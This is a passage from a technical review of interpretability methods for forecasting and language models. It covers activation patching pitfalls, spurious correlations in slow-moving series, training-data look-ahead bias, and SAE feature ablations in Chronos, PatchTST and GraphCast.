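If a researcher patches only B, a stays at 2 and the first bracket is zero, while the second bracket is zero if only A is patched and B recomputes. No number of such patches can distinguish the two explanations, even though their predictions differ by 4 points when both components change.

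How much single patches leave undetermined depends on which explanations the researcher considers. A cubic formula in a and b has ten coefficients. Patching A moves the model along one line and patching B along another. Each line can determine four coefficients, but both lines include the unaltered run, so together they determine seven and leave three, or 30.0 percent, undetermined. With five components, single patches determine 16 of the 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined. These figures apply to exactly affine connections. If the connection is an idealized softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights), single patches miss no interaction of this polynomial kind.

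Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen language models. Single patches were always at least slightly sensitive to every cubic formula, because real connections are not exactly affine. But in 171 of the runs, patching both components at once made the interaction predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one. This measures how easily an experiment could detect such an interaction, not whether the model contains one. The team chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs shared prompts.

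To look for an actual interaction, they combined four outputs:

T = Y(both patched) − Y(A patched, B held) − Y(B patched) + Y(neither)

T is how much B's effect changes when A changes. T is 9 − 6 − 7 + 4 = 0 under explanation 1 and 13 − 4 − 7 + 4 = 6 under explanation 2.

They applied this test to the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. B was a name mover, and A was an earlier head that steers name movers away from the repeated name. In the median run, the root mean square of T over 256 combinations of values was only 2.62 percent of the name mover's typical effect. Someone who had measured only the name mover could therefore usually have reused that measurement after a change to the earlier head with little error. Some combinations deviated more, and the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4 percent. A replication on 24 new prompts met both of the size limits that the team had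 registered in advance, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, so the team still describes the result as exploratory.

This is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit. For example, removing one of those earlier heads halved the effects of two later heads that favour the wrong name. The results differ because Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the heads they had not patched recompute, whereas Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output themselves. The two heads' outputs can add up almost perfectly even if the earlier head strongly affects what the later one produces.

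Both teams used language models. Forecasting transformers also have connections that bypass layers, so similar interactions are possible, but these experiments cannot show how large those interactions would be in Chronos or GraphCast.

### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can also create a combination of activations that the model would never produce by itself. For example, two units might track growth and inflation, with a correlation of 0.9. If a patch sets one unit a standard deviation above its mean and the other a standard deviation below, each value is ordinary. But if the units are jointly normal, a combination at least this unusual occurs about once in 22,000 observations.

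In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping individual activations between enough pairs of inputs will produce unnatural combinations for almost any distribution of activations. They also find that three common methods move language models' activations away from their normal distribution. One is passing the activations through an SAE, as Mishra's Chronos ablations do.

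Leaving the normal range is sometimes harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, their output will not change. The harmful cases are those in which the edit activates a part of the model that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs of four numbers into classes A and B. One of its hidden units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

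The normal inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs zero on all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the kind of direction researchers often use for steering. Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit's output to 0.5 and changes the network's answer from B to A.

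A researcher would probably count this as a success, because adding the "class A" direction produced the answer A. But the network reached that answer through a unit it doesn't normally use to recognize class A. In an extension of the example, the same edit produces a third class, C, once another input crosses a threshold. An edit that looks safe on the tested inputs can therefore behave differently on others.

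### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem with patching a single direction. In their smallest example, a network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

Unit h₁ tracks the input perfectly but has no effect on the output, like the unused inflation unit discussed earlier. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The copying goes through h₃.

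We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations start at (1, 0, 1). The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. The direction correlates with the input and passes the patching test, although neither of its units carries the signal to the output in a normal run.

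Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names in the name-completion task, first in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant, then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. They then repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that later components do not read (for the residual stream, the part that the name movers do not read). The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall above 100 percent means the preference reversed.

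| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without the unread part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction held up in both comparisons. The team also found an effective direction after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that such a direction need not reflect something the layer has learned.

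In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the method that finds these directions, object to the word "illusion". They regard the results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also note that the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this point in their own paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by almost half still matters.

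Wu and colleagues also applied the test of removing the unread part to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the three-unit network. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would have rejected the correct answer. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in the original team's code, the patch again gives 5 for h₃, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The test cannot separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because the output reads only one direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer's output has 768 dimensions.

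Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that if someone describes the three-unit network in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. But a label is normally meant to describe what a feature does in ordinary forecasts, and their warning still applies to labels of that kind because a patch can produce the expected forecast through a pathway that ordinary forecasts do not use.

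### Joint patches, natural replacements and narrower claims

Researchers who rely on interventions can answer much of this with better interventions. Patching both units reveals the redundancy in the two-unit model immediately. The test by Kadu and colleagues needs two more runs for each pair of values than single patching does. This is practical for a shortlist, since 20 features make 190 pairs, but someone has to choose the shortlist, and they will leave out any backup they don't suspect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also see interactions as useful results, because an interaction's sign and size can help reveal backups and components that work only in combination.

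Replacements can also stay closer to normal activations. Grant and colleagues trained patching directions with a penalty that grows as the patched activation moves away from the average of real activations with the intended properties. Adding a little of this penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards only the intended answer, brought a language model's patched activations closer to its natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a network trained on artificial data, replacing the usual objective with a version of the penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches gave the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time with either objective. The directions trained this way also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. The team cautions that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating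 a silent pathway but does not eliminate it.

The remaining option is to make a narrower claim, such as "Removing this feature raised the CRPS by 0.02 on these 256 series." This requires few assumptions beyond careful measurement, and it may be all a developer needs. Nanda and colleagues take a broader version of this view and would judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail on others. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed. A forecasting model tested on years of low inflation could fail in the same way when inflation rises.

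## Whether the correlation is real in slow-moving data

Before testing whether a forecast depends on an "inflation" feature, a researcher should check that the feature tracks inflation. A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most economic series and many activations change slowly. Two slow series can drift together through a whole sample by chance, and the usual significance test will then give a false positive.

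The statistician Udny Yule (1926) found a correlation of 0.95 between the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate in yearly data from 1866 to 1911. He called results like this "nonsense-correlations".

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus random noise, and regressed one on the other. A test that should find a relationship in 5 percent of unrelated pairs found one in 76 percent. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, it found one 96 percent of the time, and the regressions appeared to explain 59 percent of the variance on average.

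### How much information a slow series contains

The standard test treats every month as new information, but in a slow series most of this month's value carries over from last month. A *first-order autoregressive* series makes this precise. Each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise, and the fraction, or persistence coefficient, is 0 for pure noise and close to 1 for a slow series. For two independent series of length N with coefficients a and b, Granger and Newbold quote an approximation for the variance of their sample correlation:

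variance ≈ (1/N) · (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

Without persistence the variance would be about 1/N, so the two series behave like a smaller sample of independent observations:

effective sample size ≈ N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

*A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses the same formula for weather data. If a researcher has 200 months of data and both coefficients are 0.95, the effective sample size is 200 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 10. The correlation needed for significance at the 5 percent level rises from about 0.14 to about 0.6. (For series with a more complicated pattern of persistence, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a version of the formula that includes the correlations at every lag.)

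Searching through many features makes false matches much more likely. Suppose that all 8,192 features of an SAE are unrelated to inflation but as persistent as in this example. By the same approximation, about 70 percent would pass the 0.14 threshold and about 400 features would pass the corrected threshold. If the features were also unrelated to each other, the best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.9. A researcher who labels the best match therefore needs a much higher threshold than one who picked the feature in advance.

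A hidden unit can also change slowly even when its input changes quickly. If a unit averages the last 12 months of a series of pure noise, its values in neighbouring months share 11 of their 12 inputs, so they correlate at 11/12, or about 0.92. Forecasting models that read long, overlapping windows may have many units like this.

When persistence is below 1, more data helps, but slowly. In the example, an effective sample of 200 would take about 3,900 months, or 325 years. For random walks, where persistence is 1, more data does not help. *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) shows that as samples grow longer, the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks approaches about 0.241, a standard deviation of 0.49.

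Other measures of correlation have the same problem. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) found that the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values, approaches 0.47 as the walks get longer. With 2,000 observations, the conventional test counts any Spearman correlation above 0.044 as significant, so it will nearly always find a relationship between unrelated random walks. Shuffling the months of one series to see what chance would produce doesn't solve this, because the shuffled series no longer moves slowly. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends the analysis to distance correlation, which can also detect nonlinear relationships.

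### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists also label internal signals by what they correlate with, so they have debated this problem in detail. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

The serious dispute is about neurons said to represent *action values*. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the chance that each will bring a reward changes every so often. A popular theory says that the animal keeps a running estimate of each action's value and updates it whenever it takes that action:

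new value = old value + α(reward − old value)

The learning rate α is usually small, so the values change slowly. Researchers had reported that the activity of 10 to 40 percent of the neurons they studied in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, correlated with exactly one of the two values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the standard test for action-value neurons to simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks. Of these, 42 percent passed, when chance should have produced less than 10 percent. The same share of simulated neurons that did encode an action value passed, so the pass rate could not distinguish the two groups. The researchers then paired simulated action values with real recordings from unrelated experiments. Of the neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 36 percent passed, as did 23 percent of those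 from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not reduce the errors.

A proposed test, *session permutation*, compares each neuron's activity with the action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that tracks value should match its own session better. The test reduced the pass rate for random-walk neurons to the level expected by chance, while still detecting 29 percent of genuine action-value neurons. In existing recordings from rats, it reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32 to 3.6 percent.

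Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their earlier recordings from eight regions of the rat brain. They used session permutation and three other methods to estimate how many neurons would pass by chance. One of the three generated artificial sequences of choices and rewards from a model of each rat's learning. The other two used *phase randomization*, which breaks a neuron's activity into waves and shifts each wave by a random amount, so the new series is as slow as the original but has different timing. With each of these three methods, significantly more neurons passed than chance would explain in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still a significant number in several regions, including parts of the striatum.

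Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their data. The better action switched sides at the start of every block of trials, so the action values in different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A neuron that tracked value in its own session would therefore also correlate with values from many other sessions. Economic data could pose the same problem. A genuine US inflation feature would probably correlate with British inflation too, because oil prices affect both countries.

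However, phase randomization may be too lenient. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, found that it produced many false positives, whereas Shin and colleagues found the intended rate of about 5 percent. The results probably differ because Shin and colleagues simulated neurons with autoregressive noise around a fixed average, which suits the method, while Harris simulated activity that drifted between levels. Shin and colleagues recommend checking any method on artificial data that resembles the real data, which seems right. Their results make it hard to dismiss all action-value signals as nonsense correlations, but they don't show that the higher counts from the older tests were correct.

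Even a perfect test for nonsense correlations would not have solved the proxy problem, in which a real correlation leads to the wrong label. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated neurons that encoded only how likely the animal was to choose an action, without calculating values. The standard test wrongly classified 38 percent of them as action-value neurons.

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 139 mice that turned a wheel in response to images on a screen. They chose a different comparison for each kind of variable, depending on how it arose. Each comparison has a rough equivalent for forecasting models:

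| Variable in the mouse experiment | What the team compared it with | Equivalent for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the screen, which the team randomized | New sequences from the same random procedure | Artificial input series that the researcher generates |
| Choices and rewards | Sequences simulated from a model of each mouse's behavior | Inflation histories simulated from a statistical model |
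| Wheel speed, which the team could not model well | Wheel speeds from other mice | Inflation from other countries or periods |

### Checking a hidden unit

Testing a probe on held-out data is not enough to rule out nonsense correlations. Harris tried to predict two kinds of variable from ten unrelated simulated neurons. One variable switched between two states, as a recession indicator does, and the other drifted, as inflation does. The table shows how often the neurons appeared to help:

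| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Test on randomly chosen time points | 100% | 100% |
| Test on a continuous block | 54% | 92% |
| Train on the past, test on the future | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Training on the past and testing on the future is the most natural design for a forecaster, and it worked well for the switching variable. But slow drifts often continue from the training period into the test period, so a false relationship can also appear in the test data.

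A simple check is to correlate month-to-month changes instead of levels, which is called *differencing*. In an autoregressive series with a persistence of 0.95, consecutive monthly changes have a correlation of only −0.025, so the effective sample size returns to almost the full number of months. When Granger and Newbold differenced their random walks, the false positive rate with one explanatory variable fell from 76 to 8 percent. They also cite a regression of British consumption on two other economic series from 1947 to 1962. It explained 99 percent of the variance in levels and essentially none of the variance in changes.

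Differencing assumes that the changes are close to independent over time and that they show the relationship, but noise can hide a real relationship. If a feature equals inflation plus independent noise with a quarter of inflation's variance, the two correlate at 0.89 in levels. If inflation's persistence is 0.95, their changes correlate at only 0.41. That is still far above the threshold for 200 months, but a noisier feature could fail the test even though it tracks inflation's long swings. Granger and Newbold suggest fitting models to both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

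*Time shifts* keep the slow movements and change only the alignment. In the linear shift test, the researcher takes the middle part of the inflation series and correlates it with the unit's activations at the same dates, then at dates up to 19 months earlier or later. At the 5 percent level, Harris's cautious version requires the correlation at the true alignment to be stronger than at all 38 others. The test assumes that one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior does not depend on the date, which is hard to verify from a single history. A circular shift, which moves the end of a series to the beginning, also assumes that the two ends could plausibly join. If they don't, the jump weakens the shifted correlations and makes the real one look more significant than it is. For a forecasting model, the researcher should also decide in advance whether the unit should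 match current or future inflation, because a unit that tracks future inflation will match best at a shift other than zero.

*Simulated external series* can account for both the persistence of inflation and the search across features. The researcher fits a statistical model to inflation, generates 1,000 artificial histories from it, and finds the feature among all 8,192 that correlates best with each history. The correlation with real inflation should exceed nearly all of these best correlations. This threshold will be wrong if the statistical model doesn't reproduce inflation's persistence, trends and sudden changes. Using real series from other countries avoids the need for a model, but those series must be independent of US inflation and behave similarly.

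Interpretability researchers can also generate a model's inputs at random, as Pandey and colleagues did when they fed artificial series to Chronos and MOMENT. Neuroscientists can do this only for variables they control. If a unit's activation correlates with a property that the researcher randomized independently of everything else, the property must have affected the unit. Applying this result to real series assumes that the unit responds to them as it does to artificial ones.

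An *untrained-model baseline* tests whether the correlation comes from training. The researcher repeats the whole search on copies of the model with random weights. The comparison assumes that these copies have the same architecture and inputs as the trained model, and activations on a realistic scale. Several copies are better than one, because the best match will vary between them. A correlation that also appears in the copies need not be a nonsense correlation, because it may come from the input data, as the cycles in the random copy of GraphCast did.

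### When the model has already read the outcome

A correlation can pass the tests for persistence and still be misleading if the model learned the outcome during training. Suppose a researcher gives a recent language model a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 and finds a feature that predicts inflation in 2022. The feature may reflect price pressures that the statement describes, or it may reflect what the model read about 2022 in its training text. Economists call the second case *look-ahead bias* or leakage. The correlation with past inflation is real in both cases, but a correlation based on memory will not continue beyond the period that the training text covers.

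Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured such memories by giving language models only a date and asking whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above 2 percent. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen strong-growth quarter than to a randomly chosen weak-growth one. Random guessing gives 0.5, but a model trained only on text from before 2012 scored 0.60 on later quarters, whose outcomes could not have been in its training text. It had presumably learned general associations with dates and periods that happened to fit those outcomes. A score above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show memory.

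For a better baseline, the team used a series of models with different training cutoffs and tested each one only on dates after its cutoff. Together they scored 0.48. Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, six of them significantly above the baseline. This is good evidence that the modern models memorized something about past growth, although the data could not show whether they memorized individual quarters or only which years were good or bad.

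*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses separate regressions to test whether a model remembers an outcome and whether it uses that memory in a forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the use of memory by adding models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to a statistical model that estimates current growth. When the readings came from models that could have known the outcomes, the error ranged from 0.9 percent higher to 3.4 percent lower than with readings from the date-limited models. The test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9 to 13 percent or more, so it neither shows that memory improved the estimates nor rules it out.

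Telling a language model to ignore events after a cutoff date does not seem to work reliably. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave language models economic statistics and told them to use no other information from after the cutoff. They moved the supposed date of the forecast far into the future and left the statistics and the cutoff unchanged. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same distribution of forecasts for both dates, but none of the models tested did. A forecaster with no memory of the outcome might still treat a distant date differently for other reasons, so failing the test can be a sign of leakage but does not measure it. Eliseev and Seleznev note that passing would not prove that a model is free of bias.

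*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) tests whether the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o diverges after the earlier of their two training cutoffs. It also builds a portfolio from the currency returns the model has memorized, as a benchmark for its forecasts. Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular document seem less useful here, because Arunkumar and colleagues found that scores from such tests mainly reflected the document's period and type.

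Researchers could adapt several of these tests to features. They could give the model only the date and see whether the "inflation" feature still tracks inflation, check whether the correlation holds for months after the model's release, or look for a similar feature in a model trained only on earlier text. Leakage can also affect numerical forecasters if their pretraining data include the test series. Arunkumar and colleagues mention one time-series foundation model, MACROCAST, that avoids this by pretraining on artificial series.

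A feature that passes all these tests has a real association with inflation, but the forecast may still not depend on it, just as the earlier two-unit model did not use h₂. Neuroscience has a similar gap between association and use. Meshulam and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers silenced brain regions thought to be involved in decisions, sometimes with little effect on the animals' behavior.

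## Whether a feature's label predicts what happens when it is removed

A label that describes what a feature does should help predict the effect of removing that feature. Removing a "level shift" feature should change the forecast more than removing a comparable feature without that label, and the change should appear mainly in series whose level shifts. Researchers have removed or amplified SAE features in Chronos, PatchTST and GraphCast, which allows a partial check of such predictions. Some labeled features did affect the forecasts, but so did a GraphCast feature with no weather meaning. The study with the most ablations did not compare each feature's label with its effect.

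### Labels and effects in Chronos

That study, by Mishra, examined the largest 2024 version of Chronos. Mishra trained SAEs at three points in the encoder (the first stack of layers) and three in the decoder (the second stack), which gave a total of 49,152 features. Only 17 percent correlated well enough with a property of the artificial series to get a label. The final encoder layer had the most labels, and the most common was "seasonality", with 1,439 features. In the middle of the encoder, only 45 features had that label, while 1,024 had the label for upward level shifts.

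To measure effects, Mishra switched to real data from ETT, a benchmark of electricity transformer measurements. In each of three encoder layers, Mishra removed 64 features one at a time, chosen by the length of their directions rather than by their labels. After each removal, Chronos forecast the next 64 values for 256 stretches of data, with four random draws per forecast. Mishra also removed features cumulatively, from one up to 64.

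| Encoder layer | Share of features with a label | Median rise in CRPS, one feature removed | Largest rise | CRPS at start of cumulative removal (1 feature) | CRPS at end (64 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 | 21.54 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 | 25.32 |
| Final | 59.8% | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 | 2.73 |

The middle layer had the largest effects and the final layer had the most labels, so Mishra concludes that causal importance is "inversely related to semantic richness". Three layers are too few to show this, and these three don't fit it well. The early layer has the fewest labels but not the largest effects, and the median effect rises with the share of labeled features.

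Even a clear pattern across layers would be weak evidence about labels, because layers differ in many other ways. A comparison within a layer would be more informative, for example between the average effect of removing level-shift features and that of removing unlabeled ones. Mishra had labels and ablation results for the same SAEs but does not report this comparison or give the label, if any, of the most influential feature (number 4616).

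This omission also weakens Mishra's conclusion that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognizing repeating patterns. Mishra argues this because the layer with the largest effects also has 1,024 features for upward level shifts. But about three-quarters of the features in that layer have no label, and if the 64 tested features were typical, only about eight of them were for upward level shifts. Counting labels is also a poor way to measure importance, since an SAE can split one pattern across many features.

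### Did all 392 features matter?

Mishra ran a larger test on the final encoder layer, with 200 features, 1,024 stretches of data and eight draws per forecast. Across this and the earlier tests, all 392 single-feature ablations made the forecasts worse. Mishra takes this to mean that the model uses each tested feature and cannot recover its information from the others.

The larger test gives a reason to doubt this. Removing any one of the 200 features raised the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation across features of only 0.03. If those effects added up, removing all 200 would have raised it by about 474, but the CRPS was 3.59 with one feature removed and 3.58 with all 200 removed. Redundancy would produce the opposite pattern, as it did in the model with two identical units.

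A constant reconstruction error would produce exactly this pattern. If the untouched model scores 1.22 (3.59 minus 2.37) and the reconstruction alone raises the score to 3.59, then removing any one feature appears to add 2.37, and so does removing all 200. In that case, the 200 features had almost no effect of their own on these forecasts.

This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and Mishra does not report it. It fits Mishra's use of the untouched model as the baseline. A run with the full reconstruction and no features removed would settle the question, but the paper gives no score for one, and its cumulative curves start with one feature already removed. Any other fault common to all the edited runs, such as a mistake in putting the activations back into the model, would look the same in the results.

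Mishra's figures on feature activity support the same conclusion. Only 4.8 percent of the early-layer features were active, compared with 23.3 percent in the middle layer and 54.0 percent in the final one. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. If the ranking by length did not favor active features, only about three of the 64 ablated early-layer features would have been active, yet all 64 ablations raised the CRPS. The ranking may have favored active features, so this evidence is only suggestive.

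A rise in CRPS common to all features cannot explain differences between features in the same layer. Removing feature 4616 raised the CRPS by 38.61, while the median for its layer was 1.26. That gap could be a real effect, but noise is also a serious possibility. In the final layer, the largest effect was 11.65 in the smaller test and 2.44 in the larger one. If the larger test's 200 features included the original 64, as the ranking suggests, most of the apparent differences between those 64 disappeared with more data. Mishra ran only the smaller test on the early and middle layers.

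The middle-layer numbers are also hard to reconcile. With only feature 4616 removed, the CRPS must have been at least 38.61, but with 64 features removed it was 25.32. If 4616 was one of the 64, either removing the others offset some of the damage or the estimates are very noisy. Mishra calls the findings from this set-up "directional but statistically limited", which seems right.

Removing 64 features from the final layer improved the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73 in the smaller test but barely changed it in the larger one. Mishra suggests that these features help Chronos with other kinds of data but make its forecasts worse on ETT. Given the larger test, though, there may be no improvement to explain.

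*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports redundant components in the intermediate layers of several leading models, which also makes it less likely that a large forecaster needs every feature. Chronos could still have crucial features in its middle layers. Mishra edited the residual stream, which is the running total of the layers' outputs, and damage to that total can be severe even if the model would still forecast well without any one layer's contribution.

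### Why PatchTST gives such a different picture

Yıldırım's experiment seems to show the reverse of Mishra's. Amplifying PatchTST's ten most active features fivefold changed the forecasts by at most 0.061 across eight benchmarks and four forecast lengths. That is small compared with the series' standard deviation of about 1, but it is larger relative to the model's own errors. On the seven benchmarks for which Yıldırım gives the average absolute error, the shift was between 4 and 23 percent of that error, with the highest figures for electricity use and road traffic. The experiment had no control features, so it is hard to say how large a shift to expect from this kind of edit.

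Yıldırım checked two other explanations for the small effects. The first was that the edited part of the model does nothing, but setting all its activations to zero raised the squared error by a median of 6.8 percent, and by 131 percent for the shortest forecasts of electricity use. The second was that the SAE distorts the activations too much for the test to mean anything. Replacing the activations with reconstructions from the largest SAEs, without amplifying any features, changed the error by between −0.9 and +2.9 percent. The Chronos study did not include this baseline.

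These results still don't establish that features matter in Chronos but not in PatchTST, because the two experiments differed in more than the model. Mishra removed features, whereas Yıldırım multiplied their activations by five. That adds four times a feature's usual contribution, so in a roughly linear model, removing the same features would have moved the forecasts only a quarter as far. Yıldırım also measured how far the forecasts moved, whereas Mishra measured how much worse they became.

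The edits were also in different places. Yıldırım changed activations inside a feed-forward layer, while the rest of the information bypassed that layer unchanged. Mishra edited the residual stream, where much less information can bypass the change. Finally, Yıldırım trained a separate one-layer model for each benchmark and forecast length, with 16 to 128 numbers per position, while Chronos is a pretrained model with 710 million weights. Any of these differences could explain much of the contrast, even before allowing for the reconstruction error in Mishra's results.

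Yıldırım studied whether standard benchmarks require a model to pack many overlapping features into a few dimensions. Yıldırım did not label the features, so we can't tell from the result whether a label would have predicted a feature's effects.

### Labeled features and their controls

Liu and Xie come closest to testing that prediction directly. Their protocol, TSEVAL, gives a feature six separate checks:

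| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How closely the SAE reproduces the original activations |
| Coherence | Whether the feature is active in a consistent set of variables and situations |
| Calibration | How closely its activation follows the best match among eight measurable patterns, such as slope or volatility |
| Forecast sensitivity | How much the forecast loss changes when the feature is missing from the reconstruction |
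| Hidden control | Whether subtracting the feature from the original activation has a similar effect |
| Input baselines | Whether the feature adds anything to methods that score only the model's inputs |

A correlational label rests on calibration alone, which Liu and Xie keep apart from forecast sensitivity.

Their comparison of five types of SAE on PatchTST shows why the separation is useful: how well an SAE's features matched measurable patterns did not predict how well it preserved the forecasts. On ETTh2, one of the ETT datasets, the type with the best match had a correlation of 0.75, but its reconstructions changed the forecasts the most. The changes were small for all five types, at most about 0.5 percent of the forecasts' variance. On ETTh1, the type with the best match changed the forecasts second least.

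For the removal test, Liu and Xie used their own type of SAE, which has some features shared by all the variables in a dataset and others private to one variable. On ETTh1, two of the selected shared features correlated with the steepness of the series at 0.74 and 0.72, and two private features correlated with the volatility of their own variable, both at 0.60. Liu and Xie removed selected features like these and measured how far the forecast moved from the forecast under the full reconstruction. They did the same for control features that were active about as often but matched the patterns less well. The table shows the shift for the selected features divided by the shift for their controls, so 1 means no difference.

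| Dataset | Shared features | Private features |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 2.04 | 2.97 |
| ETTh2 | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| ETTm1 | 2.40 | 1.30 |

For shared features, a good match with a physical pattern predicted a larger effect from removal, about twice that of the control on every dataset. For private features, it predicted a much larger effect on ETTh1 but almost no increase on ETTh2. Liu and Xie therefore claim only that selected features are relevant to the forecast.

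The test was small, with one trained SAE per dataset and 12 inputs per feature, all of which activated the feature strongly. Some of the difference may also reflect stronger activations, since the team did not match activation strength. The test also measured only how far the forecast moved. If a feature passes on the slope, removing it should make the forecast flatter or steeper in a predictable way, but a large shift could just as well come from a change in level. The results therefore support using these labels to guess which features matter, but they don't confirm what the features do.

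Liu and Xie say that their sensitivity score is "not a causal effect estimator", although it is based on an intervention. The change in the forecast is a causal effect of that particular edit. But they do not claim that the score captures everything the feature contributes to an ordinary forecast, or that a pattern such as slope causes the later values of the real series. Their narrower description is accurate because they measured one kind of edit inside a reconstruction.

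### A GraphCast feature with no weather meaning

The lack of a label can also mislead, because a feature with no recognizable meaning may still be important. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether such features matter in GraphCast. They used the SAE that MacMillan and Ouellette had trained on the model's eighth layer, and looked for features that follow GraphCast's mesh, the fixed network of points on which it computes.

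To identify mesh features, Gu and Last rotated the whole atmosphere around the globe by five angles between 45 and 270 degrees and ran the model on each rotated version. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, while a mesh feature should stay at the same points. Six features clearly stayed in place at all five angles.

They then set these features to zero, one at a time, throughout 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates in 2020. They measured the error in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), a standard summary of large-scale weather. Removing one mesh feature raised this error by 1.50 metres, or 19 percent. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the land added almost no error. The second result also rules out a large reconstruction error, the explanation that seems likely for Chronos, because it would have shown up in both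 ablations.

MacMillan and Ouellette had described such features as undesirable for interpretation and left open whether they also harm the forecasts. Gu and Last's result suggests that the trained model depends on this feature, although a model trained on a different mesh might not depend on anything similar. Some other mesh features had much smaller effects, especially those active at fewer points, and the effects also varied between weather variables.

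The feature's role is still unclear. Gu and Last suggest that mesh features might help carry local signals around the globe. This is plausible, since some points on the mesh have long-range connections and others do not. However, in a preliminary test, they amplified a storm feature and found that removing another mesh feature had almost no effect on the resulting changes.

Another possibility is that a feature active at the same points in all weather has nearly the same activation there every time, and so carries little information about the weather. Later layers could still depend on that constant value, and removing it would take them outside their normal range. Mean ablation, which would replace the activation at each point with its average at that point, would test this. If the error then stayed the same, the model would depend on the constant value and not on any information in the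 feature. Gu and Last's mesh ablations set the features to zero, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Convection, rotation and weaker storms

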